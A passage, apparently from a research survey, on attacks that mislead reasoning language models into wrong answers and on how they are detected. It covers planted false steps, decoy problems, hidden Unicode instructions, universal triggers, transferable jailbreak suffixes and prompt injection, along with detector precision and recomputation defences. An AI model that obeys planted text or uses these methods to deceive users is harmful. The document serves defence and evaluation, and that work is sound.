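Auditing tool calls can catch an attack without recognising the planted text, however closely that text imitates the model. An agent summarising a business document has no reason to open a remote connection or upload changed code, so the application can block these actions or ask the user to approve them. Illendula and colleagues recommend checking tool calls instead of relying on the agent's final reply, and isolating the agent to limit the damage if a check fails. Checking tool calls would have caught the attacks in both of their tasks. It is harder to detect an attack this way when the user's own task involves network connections or code changes, because the malicious action then resembles the legitimate one.

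The audit would not detect AdversarialCoT, because the system runs only the search it was built to run. The application would have to check the answer itself, for example by asking the question again without the document that most influenced it. If the answer changes, the user should see that it depends on a single source. FORGE would probably evade this check, because its other documents would still support the false claim. Detecting it would require checking the answer against sources the attacker is unlikely to have written.

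## Noticed by whom: measuring imperceptibility

Imperceptibility is how unlikely a specified observer is to notice that an attack took place. Claims that an attack is "stealthy" often omit the observer, but a web page that fools someone who reads only a summary of it may look very strange to anyone who opens it.

### Why text has no faint changes

The idea of an imperceptible attack comes from work on image classifiers. A digital image is a grid of numbers, for example brightness values from 0 to 255, and an attacker can change all of them slightly. If xᵢ is the original value of pixel i and x′ᵢ is the altered value, the attacker allows only changes that satisfy

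> |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

With ε = 2, no pixel moves by more than 2 levels, and few people could tell the two images apart.

Text can't be changed in steps that small. The smallest visible edit adds, removes or replaces one character, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. In the bookmark problem, changing 18 boxes to 16 replaces one character and lowers the correct answer from 42 to 37. Adding that the library opened in 1962 takes dozens of characters and leaves the answer at 42.

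In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. They replace the single bound with four constraints an attacker may have to meet: keep the meaning, keep the text grammatical, change few characters, and avoid looking altered. The last constraint depends on the setting, since a sentence that seems normal in a young child's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper.

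### Five observers

At least five observers could notice a reasoning attack. One kind of user sees only the final answer, and another also reads the working. The operator of the application can see the whole input, including retrieved documents. An automatic filter scans text for whatever its developer chose. The target model processes every token and may follow an error, correct it or mention it. The table lists the evidence available to each observer. The entries follow from how the attacks work and are not measured rates.

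| Attack | User who sees the answer | User who reads the working | Operator who sees the input | Automatic filter | Target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain | A plausible wrong number | An extra step with no purpose | A rare phrase and odd worked examples | The phrase, if the filter knows it | Usually follows the extra step |
| SEED-P | A plausible wrong number | Coherent working with the wrong numbers | The operator is the attacker | Nothing, if it only checks arithmetic | Sometimes corrects the error |
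| Decoy problem | The right answer, perhaps after a delay | A long detour | A puzzle in the document and a high token count | The puzzle, if its wording is standard | Usually solves the puzzle |
| AdversarialCoT | A plausible false answer | An argument that may rest on one document | A page that argues for a false claim | No command to find | Sometimes rejects the argument |

Hiding the reasoning keeps the user from seeing evidence of the attack, such as the extra step in BadChain, but doesn't change the attack itself. A summary of the reasoning may not help much, because the model that writes it could leave that step out.

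### Characters that a screen doesn't show

Attacks that exploit character encoding come close to the faint changes possible in images. Computers store each character as a number, and some characters are invisible or look the same as others. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) call a change imperceptible if the text looks the same on screen, or so similar that an average reader wouldn't notice the difference in a common font. They used invisible characters, lookalike letters, codes that change the order in which characters are displayed, and backspaces that remove text from the display.

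In one of their examples, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321, and a translation system wrote 4321 in its French version. In the bookmark problem, a teacher could likewise see "keeps 24 bookmarks" while the model reads 42. The model would then calculate 360 − 42 = 318 and 318 ÷ 8 = 39.75. This answer is correct for the stored question but wrong for the displayed one, so whether this is data tampering or a reasoning attack depends on which version counts as the question. The teacher would see nothing odd in the worksheet but might well question an answer that includes a fraction of a bookmark.

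These results are now mainly of historical interest. Boucher and colleagues attacked translation systems, toxicity detectors and other models that predate today's chatbots. A single change could significantly reduce a model's performance, and three changes could break most of the models.

Current chat models are harder to attack this way. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, on trivia questions containing hidden instructions to reply with a different word from the correct answer. Without tools or hints, the models obeyed at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code but no hints, the rates ranged from 0% to 11%. Rates approached 100% only when the model had the tool and the prompt pointed out the hidden characters, which someone who controls only a web page normally can't arrange.

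Lookalike letters may be more durable. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many lookalikes, but that some characters people can read easily still cause the models to fail.

Boucher and colleagues published an online tool that checks text for changes that readers don't notice, and an application can delete invisible characters before the model reads them. Graves warns that deleting all of them would damage some emoji and Indic scripts, so a filter should look for the patterns that encode messages. When models used a tool to follow hidden instructions, they also typically wrote code to decode the text, and an operator who audits tool calls could see that code.

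### Edit distance, similarity and perplexity

Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It is easy to calculate, but it compares stored characters rather than what a reader sees. The title of *Bad Characters* contains 1,000 invisible characters, so it is 1,000 edits away from a plain copy that looks identical. The typing error "teh" is only two edits away from "the", yet most readers would spot it if they were looking. Experts also disagree about how much noise is perceptible, so *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) tests several levels. When a platform plants false steps after a question, as in SEED, the edit distance for the question is zero because its text hasn't changed.

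To measure similarity of meaning, researchers use a model that turns each text into a vector. If u and v are the two vectors, their cosine similarity is

> cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The result depends on where researchers set the minimum. TextFooler, a 2019 attack that swaps words for synonyms, accepted a similarity of 0.5 between the old word and the new one. This let it change a "riveting" film and its "romantic ride" into a "baffling" film and a "sappy motorbike".

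Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set stricter similarity minimums, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate against BERT, a text classifier of that period, fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets. The word minimum mattered most. On short film reviews, removing it raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

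This also affects comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than an older attack's, but the older one did slightly better when Morris and colleagues gave both the same constraints. A higher success rate is weak evidence that a method is better if its rival had to meet a stricter standard of stealth.

Similarity scores are poor at detecting arithmetic differences. Two versions of the bookmark problem that differ only in the number of boxes would probably have almost identical vectors, even though their answers differ. SEED-P takes its steps from a neighbouring problem of this kind.

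Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For tokens x₁ to x_N, it is

> exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, … , xᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 10, the text's perplexity is 10. A filter could reject text whose perplexity is above some limit, which should catch strings of unrelated tokens like the ones Si and colleagues add to prolong reasoning.

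Averaging can hide a short string in a long document. Suppose ordinary tokens have a probability of 1 in 10, and an attacker adds ten strange tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. Among 40 ordinary tokens, they raise the perplexity from 10 to about 40, but among 990 they raise it to only 10.7. A filter that checks short stretches separately avoids this problem but will flag more names, formulas and code. Neither version is likely to catch a decoy puzzle or a false argument in fluent prose, because the wording isn't surprising.

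### What readers notice

Human studies directly measure whether people notice a change, if they ask the right question. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had two people per task judge whether an altered sentence was similar to the original. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below 4, which means "agree".

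Another study, *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), concludes that most of its altered texts are "humanly imperceptible" because volunteers put 77% of them in the correct category on one dataset and 84% on another. Correct classification suggests that the volunteers understood the texts, but a reader can understand a clumsy sentence and still notice that it is clumsy. The same volunteers rated the altered texts as less fluent than the originals.

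Morris and colleagues also mixed real and altered film reviews and asked people which were which. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the stricter constraints, their accuracy fell to 58.8%, but the attack rarely worked.

In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people texts from nine word-swapping attacks, including only altered texts that had already fooled a classifier. Participants labelled 60.33% of the altered texts as computer-altered, but also 21.43% of the originals. If both kinds are equally common, these rates give an accuracy of (60.33 + 78.57) ÷ 2, or about 69%, almost the same as in the earlier study.

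Participants also disagreed with the intended label, positive or negative, on 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points of the disagreement. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead treat the full 28% as the share of texts whose meaning the attack changed.

Participants flagged 86.8% of the altered texts they found least clear, but only 25.5% of those they found clearest, not far above the rate for originals. The attacks in the study swapped words mechanically. A language model can now write a fluent decoy or a well-argued false document, which people may be less likely to notice.

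The findings on grammar are less reliable. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants flagged 45% of texts with grammar errors and 73% of texts without them, a result that surprised the researchers. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so the researchers may have interpreted the answers in reverse. That would also explain why one attack appeared to have the fewest errors when people saw its texts alone but the most when people compared them with the originals.

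The results don't apply directly to reasoning attacks. The texts were English reviews of at most 50 words, and participants knew that a program had altered some of them. Someone reading a long contract for another purpose would probably notice less. The studies also tested people who read the input, while a chatbot's user often sees only the output.

### Judge models and the model's own report

Judge models are cheaper than human readers, but *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) found that they missed many cases of hidden manipulation in replies when their instructions didn't say which kind to expect. A judge whose instructions name the attack may therefore seem far more capable than it would be in use. The result also depends on what the judge can read. In the SEED tests, GPT-4o judged from the solution whether someone had attacked the prompt, so it stood in for a user who reads the working, not for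 an operator.

Another measure is whether the target model reports the manipulation, which is different from noticing it. A model may correct a false step without mentioning it, or ignore a planted passage and summarise the rest, as GLM-5.2 often did in the trials by Illendula and colleagues. A model that reports nothing may have followed the attack, missed it or resisted it. If the model mentions the problem only in hidden reasoning, the user still doesn't find out.

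### A detection rate without a false-alarm rate

Peng and colleagues report that GPT-4o flagged 3.2% of its own zero-shot MATH solutions under SEED-S. They don't report how often it flags clean solutions, so the figure is hard to interpret. A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by d ÷ f, where d is the share of attacked solutions that the detector flags and f is the share of clean solutions it flags.

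If the judge flags 0.1% of clean solutions, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 32, even though the judge misses nearly everything. If it flags 3.2% of clean solutions, an alarm doesn't change the odds. At 9%, the rate at which the doctoral students flagged clean MATH solutions, an alarm would be evidence against an attack, because it would multiply the odds by 3.2 ÷ 9, or about 0.36. The judge did flag 43.9% of solutions under UPA, which puts the answer before the working, so it responded to something, but that doesn't show how often it flags clean solutions.

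### When attacks are rare

Even a detector that responds strongly to attacks can be wrong in most of its alarms. If π is the share of queries that someone has attacked, the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

> precision = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one query in a thousand is an attack, and a detector catches 44% of attacks (about the judge's rate for UPA) and flags 5% of clean queries. Among 100,000 queries, it would catch 44 of the 100 attacks and flag 4,995 of the 99,900 clean queries. Only 44 of its 5,039 alarms, or 0.9%, would be correct. The table shows how this percentage changes with fewer false alarms.

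| Clean queries flagged | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 4,995 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 44 | 999 | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 44 | 100 | 31% |
| 0.044% | 44 | 44 | 50% |

Catching more attacks helps much less than flagging fewer clean queries. If a detector caught all 100 attacks but still flagged 5% of clean queries, only 2% of its alarms would be correct.

The 5% is an assumption, but published detectors of prompt injection have similar problems. *PromptShield* (2025) found that an existing detector caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless inputs. If one input in a thousand were an attack, its precision would be below 1%. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one detector's precision was 89.3% when one input in ten was an attack, but 7.0% when one in a thousand was.

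AUROC, a common summary score, can conceal this. It is the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random clean case, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. If one case in a thousand were an attack, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

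The choice of clean cases also affects precision. At the 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% with ordinary clean cases and 3.9% with only clean cases that were hard to tell from attacks. Tests of a detector of bad reasoning should therefore include clean solutions with ordinary mistakes, changes of approach and unusual methods, since a careful model produces all of these without an attacker.

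*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how many attacks a detector catches when it is allowed to flag only 1% of clean cases. This is more useful than accuracy, but a 1% false-alarm rate is still too high for a service where attacks are rare. Verifying a much lower rate takes a large test. If a detector raises no alarms on 500 clean solutions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.044% would take nearly 7,000 clean solutions without an alarm.

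An operator can also check fewer queries. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to be more common. If a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of clean cases, its precision is 8.3% when one case in a thousand is an attack and 47.6% when one in a hundred is. Low precision is also more tolerable when an alarm only triggers a second check. A platform could recalculate a drug dose after every alarm, but it couldn't block every flagged request, because thousands would be legitimate.

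### Failed attacks lower the detection rate

As in the SEED tests, counting failed attempts can make an attack look harder to detect than it is. If S is the share of attempts that succeed, the overall rate is

> D = S × D_success + (1 − S) × D_failure

Suppose an attack succeeds in 10% of attempts, and a reader notices 80% of the successes and none of the failures. The reader catches four out of five wrong answers, and only 2% of all attempts end in a wrong answer that the reader misses. But the detection rate across all attempts is 8%, which makes the attack look better hidden than it is.

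For a user, the relevant detection rate is the share of successful attacks that are detected, because a failed attack leaves the answer correct. An operator who wants to block an attacker's account also has reason to count failed attempts, since an attacker who fails may succeed later. Researchers should publish the detection rates for successful attacks and for all attempts, along with the false-alarm rate on clean cases.

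### Checking the answer instead of the text

All these measures detect signs of manipulation in a text, but a user who wants a correct answer can check the answer itself. In the SEED-P version of the bookmark problem, the arithmetic is correct but the answer, 37, is wrong. If 8 schools get 37 bookmarks each and the library keeps 24, the total is 8 × 37 + 24 = 320, but the question gives 18 boxes of 20, which is 360. This check needs only the question and the answer, so it works even when the product hides the reasoning.

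For harder problems, the user can get a second solution from another model and compare the two. This works only if the second model doesn't receive the attacker's text, because two models that read the same planted document may give the same false answer. A platform that alters every request could also mislead both. The comparison doesn't reveal an attack that only makes the reasoning longer.

The second model will sometimes make its own mistakes, so many disagreements will have nothing to do with an attack. These false alarms waste less effort than a text detector's, because when two models disagree on a question with one correct answer, at least one is wrong, and the user has a reason to check the answer even if there was no attack.

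## What lets an attack work across models, tasks and products

An outsider who plants text usually can't tell which model will process it or what question the model will be asked. A success rate measured on one model and one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of how often the same text would work elsewhere.

### Four kinds of generalisation

Suppose an attacker finds a sentence that makes one small model get the bookmark problem wrong. The sentence generalises across inputs if it also causes errors on other word problems, and across models if it works on a model the attacker never tried. It generalises across tasks if it also disrupts a different kind of task, such as comparing two contracts. It generalises across prompting settings if it works with and without worked examples in the prompt, or with the model's reasoning switched on and off.

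A single average can hide these differences. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time on one model and never on four others averages 12%, the same as an attack that succeeds 12% of the time on all five. An attacker who knows that the victim uses the vulnerable model would much prefer the first attack.

An attack method can also work across many questions and models even if it needs new text for each one. SEED worked on every model in its main tests, but an assistant had to write new false steps for each question. CatAttack reused attacks that had succeeded on one model, but after human checks, only about a tenth of them also worked on DeepSeek R1. Forged reasoning written in one model's style often failed on another model. An attack takes more work if the attacker has to search again for each question or model.

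### One trigger for many inputs

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for universal triggers by optimising one piece of text on many inputs at once:

> choose t to minimise the average of L(ỹ, f(t, x)) over inputs x

Here x is an input, t is the trigger, and f(t, x) is the model's prediction when the trigger comes first. The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to give the attacker's chosen answer ỹ. The search starts from a repeated word such as "the" and uses gradients to find better replacements. The search requires access to a model's internals, but using the finished trigger does not.

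Wallace and colleagues tested an attack on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They searched for an attack word using two models and kept a third for testing. In cases where the original second sentence followed from the first, adding "nobody" to the start of it cut accuracy from 89% to below 0.2% on the two search models, and from 91% to 0.5% on the third.

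Those figures suggest almost perfect transfer, but "nobody" may change the correct answer, because a reader could take it as denying the sentence. "Championship" has no negative meaning and still reduced accuracy to below 1% on all three models, so the weakness was probably real. The researchers found that the triggers matched known biases in the dataset. Models trained on the same examples may well learn the same shortcuts, which would explain why the triggers transferred.

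Triggers transferred less evenly in reading comprehension, where a model copies the answer to a question from a paragraph. Each trigger contained the false answer surrounded by other words. A trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on the model used to find it and between 4.2% and 21.9% of the time on three others. When the researchers used more than one model to find the trigger, success fell to 34.4% on that first model but rose on each of the others, to between 7.3% and 33.5%. So an attacker may have to accept less success on a known model to get more on unknown ones.

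Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, tested whether attacks transfer across tasks. They searched for triggers on RoBERTa, an early language model, using ordinary text and no information about its later tasks. They then adapted RoBERTa to six classification tasks, including detecting fake reviews and sorting news by topic. Each adapted model classified a text by filling a blank in a prompt, such as "It was a ___ movie".

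The most successful set of triggers turned an average of 49.9% of correct classifications into errors. An attempt counted as a success if any of three triggers worked, which gives the attacker extra chances, but the researchers scored sets of three random phrases of the same length the same way. The random phrases averaged 17.7% over the six tasks, so the search accounts for about 32 percentage points of the triggers' success rate. The same set of triggers averaged about 41% on BERT, another early model.

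The attack's success depended heavily on the prompting setting. The researchers tried four prompt templates per task, and on news topics the success rate was 43.9%, with a spread of plus or minus 38.3 points. The triggers didn't work on models that the researchers had fine-tuned conventionally, with no blank to fill. A trigger can therefore work on both fake news and film reviews but fail when a developer adapts the same model differently.

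### The dispute over jailbreak triggers

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied a similar search to jailbreaks. They optimised a fixed suffix on 25 harmful requests and two or four open models at once, to make each model begin its reply by agreeing. They then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests and on commercial models whose internals they couldn't see. The table shows how often each model complied.

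| Target | Plain request | Better of two suffixes from two models | One suffix from four models | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column shows how often an attacker succeeds with four tries per request, so it is a poor guide to how well one fixed text works. On PaLM-2, each try also produced eight replies, and the try counted as a success if any of them complied. The paper's main text gives slightly higher top rates for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%).

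Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes transferred best to the GPT models because Vicuna, one of their source models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that a longer search could make transfer worse, probably because the suffix became too specific to the source models.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran the same kind of search on 13 open models. They averaged the results of three triggers for each combination of source models and subtracted the rate at which each model gave harmful replies without a trigger. Triggers made with Zou and colleagues' source models had an average effect of zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β.

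Triggers didn't reliably transfer between models, even between the two sizes of Llama 2 chat model. Searching for triggers directly on the 13-billion-parameter version raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. The resistant models had been trained on comparisons of better and worse replies. Models trained to refuse only by copying example replies were much easier to attack, and most triggers for these models also worked on harmful requests from other collections.

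Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the earlier results, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They don't claim the earlier results were wrong. The two studies used different standards. Zou and colleagues often reported the best suffix or a combination of several, whereas Meade and colleagues wanted a search to produce a good trigger in most runs, and the trigger to work on most other models.

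How reliably an attack must transfer depends on the attacker. Someone who can test suffixes on the target needs only one that works, so the results of Zou and colleagues are reason for concern. An outside author who gets one attempt at an unknown model needs reliable transfer, which Meade and colleagues did not find.

### Why wrong answers may transfer differently

A jailbreak suffix has to do nearly the same thing for every request, which is to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. The model then supplies the rest from what it knows. Wrong answers have no such common opening. A text that makes a model answer 37 to the bookmark problem is useless on most other problems, so a universal trigger must either force the same answer everywhere or disrupt many different calculations. Forcing one answer is easier in a classification task with three options than in open-ended maths.

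A more capable model can write a more useful reply to a forbidden request once a jailbreak stops it refusing, but it is also more likely to detect the false arithmetic in a reasoning attack, such as 18 × 20 = 320. Suppliers also disagree about what a model should refuse, but they all train towards the same correct answers in arithmetic, which should leave fewer shared errors for a trigger to exploit.

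A misleading argument might transfer better than a string of odd tokens, because its effect depends on meaning and not on how a particular model splits up text. A planted claim about an obscure company could mislead every model that reads it, since none of them can check it by calculation. Better models therefore probably have the greatest advantage in maths and the smallest on facts they have to look up. A proper test would need the same search, models and number of attempts for both goals.

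### Does more reasoning protect a model?

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks better when they reason for longer. Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers. The models had to add, multiply or solve competition problems. Their prompt told them to ignore a marked passage, and the attacker could write almost anything inside it. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7.

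In one attack, the passage contained many examples of the mistake the attacker wanted. With a fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose first, apparently because models with very little time to reason couldn't follow the pattern of multiplying by 7.

Another attack used a second model that made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. More reasoning generally helped the target model resist this attack too. In a browsing test, attackers planted instructions on a web page to make the model output a chosen word, and their success rate fell to zero in most settings as the model reasoned more.

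Extra reasoning helped much less when an attacker could reword a request for forbidden content. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because many harmful requests have a version that a model can reasonably answer. Reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it doesn't settle which requests an unclear rule forbids.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 21%, 20% and 19% at the three highest. The test measured transfer between settings of one model, and the goal was forbidden content, so it doesn't show how well wrong-answer attacks transfer between models.

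The study found two ways that attackers might exploit a model's ability to vary how much it reasons. The first, a "think less" attack, gets the model to reason only briefly, which makes other attacks easier. It worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and an operator could look for unusually short reasoning. The second, which the researchers call "nerd sniping", draws the model into unusually long reasoning. Except at the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The extra reasoning may not have caused the failures, since a hard question or a confusing attack could produce both.

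These results are limited evidence about reasoning attacks, because the prompt marked exactly which text the model should distrust, and a teacher's worksheet has no such label. The attacks also relied mostly on instructions and examples. More reasoning may be less effective at removing planted errors, because models can accept a supplied result after a brief check or spend a long time checking work on the wrong problem, as in the prefill tests.

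### The reply from open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a reasoning budget between 100 and 16,000 tokens. When a model reached the budget, they made it answer, and when it stopped early, they added "Wait," to make it continue.

Longer reasoning generally helped against prompt injection. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Its resistance to revealing a secret from its prompt rose from around 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to prompts that explicitly told the models to follow no other instructions. These prompts are similar to the marked passage in the OpenAI tests.

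The results reversed when the researchers examined the reasoning instead of the final reply. They now counted a failure whenever unwanted text appeared anywhere in the chain of thought. By this measure, the resistance of R1-Qwen-14B to injections fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. They explain the fall with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of being unwanted, the chance that L tokens contain at least one is

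> P ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.01%, the bound is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

Most wrong-answer attacks should be judged by the model's final answer, not by whether an error appears in its reasoning. If a model writes 18 × 20 = 320 and later corrects it, the attack has failed. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about injections, since the attacker usually cares only about the final output. But exposing a secret in the reasoning still counts as a success for the attacker, because the model can't undo the exposure.

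The same is true of actions that a model takes while it reasons. In a simulated test, a Phi-4 reasoning model's resistance to unsafe tool calls fell from 100% with 100 tokens to about 87% with 8,000. This evidence is only preliminary because the model had no built-in tool use, but a longer chain of thought could give an attacker more chances to make a model call a tool before it reconsiders.

The two studies agree more than the title of the reply suggests. Both found that extra reasoning helps a model follow a clear rule about untrusted text but does little for ambiguous or harmful requests. They differ mainly because Wu and colleagues also considered attackers who can read the reasoning or act through it. Wu and colleagues tested no attack meant to cause a wrong answer, so the stronger evidence on such attacks comes from two OpenAI models released in 2024.

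*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, which would explain why the benefit varies. Extra reasoning would therefore help most in models that already resist attacks and do little for models that are easily misled. If the hypothesis is right, a developer could make extra reasoning more useful by first training the model lightly on attacked examples.

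### Models that reason in internal vectors

Writing out its reasoning gives a model a chance to reconsider a misleading cue, and models that reason in vectors instead of words may lose some of that chance. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such vector models, five with maths problems in text and three with images. The attack on the text models placed three or five tokens before each question, using gradients to find ones that favoured a wrong answer. Unlike ThoughtSteer, it doesn't need a backdoor. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for two of the vector models and two small models that reason in words.

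| Model | Reasons in | No attack | Five-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | Vectors | 56.0% | 3.9% |
| SIM-CoT | Vectors | 42.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Words | 40.7% | 25.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Words | 77.3% | 61.4% |

CODI and Llama make the best comparison because CODI was built from the same Llama model. The search continued until it stopped improving or the model gave a wrong answer, so every model had many chances to fail. This inflates all four drops, but it is unlikely to explain why the vector models did so much worse.

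Numbers in the prefix caused much of the drop in accuracy. In one comparison, CODI's accuracy fell to 7.8% when the search could use any token, but only to 26% when the search couldn't use numbers. A stray number before a word problem shouldn't change the answer, but it may look like one of the quantities in the calculation.

Whether an attack transfers between models can depend on the task, so claims about transfer should specify it. In the image tests, Chen and colleagues made small changes to images to mislead the model SkiLa, then showed the altered images to another model, Monet. Monet's accuracy fell to 0% on one set of questions but stayed at 97% on another. The researchers had selected questions that all the models answered correctly without an attack, so ordinary errors don't explain the difference. They suggest that image size may have contributed.

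### What products let an attacker change

An attack can work on many models and still be impossible to use against a particular product. For example, Anthropic bans prefill in recent Claude models, but this doesn't affect a platform that runs an open-weight model itself. The table gives the practical consequences for several attacks.

| Attack | Hosted model with hidden reasoning and no prefill | Open-weight model on the platform's own machines |
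|---|---|---|
| False opening steps | The platform can add them to the prompt but can't make them the start of the reply | The platform can put them in the reply or the hidden reasoning |
| Answer-first instruction | The instruction controls the visible reply, usually after hidden reasoning | The platform can force an answer before any reasoning |
| Optimised prefix or suffix | The attacker must test through the API or transfer text from another model | The attacker can use gradients if the weights are available |
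| Decoy problem in a web page | Possible if the application retrieves the page | Possible if the application retrieves the page |
| Document revised with feedback | The attacker sees the answer and perhaps a summary | The attacker can read the full reasoning on a private copy |

These restrictions hinder a dishonest platform more than an outside author, who needs only a page that the application will read.

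Hiding a model's reasoning makes some searches harder, but attackers may still recover part of it. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants exposed the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini. Each model failed at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Access rules also differ between suppliers and change over time, as Anthropic's did for prefill. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hid their models' reasoning, while xAI's commercial service Grok exposed it. A test of an attack should therefore state the model version, the date and the fields the attacker could change, since the same attack may be impossible on the supplier's next model.

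### Checks that compute the answer again

The most direct defence is to solve the question again without the suspect text. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for this from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that reasons in words. It answered 70.7% of clean questions correctly but only 32.3% of attacked ones. When the researchers kept the attacked question but replaced the model's reasoning with its reasoning from the clean version, accuracy rose to 70.3%, so nearly all the damage had come through the reasoning.

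Solving a clean copy of the question from scratch should therefore protect a model like this one, but it may not protect every vector model. With RoT, one of the five text models, the same replacement raised accuracy on attacked questions only from 0.7% to 1.0%, compared with 24.3% on clean questions. The prefix must have influenced RoT's answer without going through its reasoning vectors.

Recomputation also requires a question that can be separated from the text that may contain the attack. An application can easily drop a worksheet's printed solution, but if the user asks about a fact on a web page, removing the page removes the evidence too.

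Repeated sampling with a majority vote removes errors that vary from run to run. Suppose an attack makes a model answer 37 in 30% of runs, and the runs are independent. In five runs, the chance that at least three give 37 is

> 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 16%

If the attack works in 60% of runs, the same calculation gives 68%, so voting makes the result worse. Voting also does nothing if the attack always works on 30% of questions and never on the rest. The attack still works in 30% of runs on average, but all five runs on a vulnerable question agree on the wrong answer, as samples tended to do under BadChain. Five runs also cost about five times as much as one, which makes a slowdown attack more expensive for the victim.

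Wu and colleagues describe the effect of such parallel methods on robustness as "largely unexplored". Voting might be more useful if each run received different input. Zaremba and colleagues mention a related method for images, in which a system adds random noise to several copies of an image and takes the consensus. An application that answers factual questions could give each run a different page, so that a single planted page controls only one vote. But this would fail on questions that require facts from several pages, and an attacker could plant more pages.

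A calculation tool prevents false arithmetic, but it doesn't prevent SEED-P from inserting correct calculations that use the wrong numbers. A model can write a short program for the whole problem, but it still has to copy the right numbers and choose the right operations. The application should therefore check the program's inputs against the original question, preferably using a model that hasn't read the attacker's text.

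Each of these checks needs testing against an attacker who knows about it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that defences appear stronger than they are when researchers test them against fixed attacks or weak searches. For example, a vote might stop an attack written for a single run, but an attacker who knows about the vote could choose text that produces the same wrong answer every time.

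### Seven conditions for a feasible attack

A practical wrong-answer attack has to meet seven conditions:

1. The product lets the attacker write to the part of the input that the attack changes.
2. The altered question has the same correct answer as the original.
3. The attack causes more errors than harmless changes do, with the same number of attempts.
4. A named observer doesn't notice the successful attempts.
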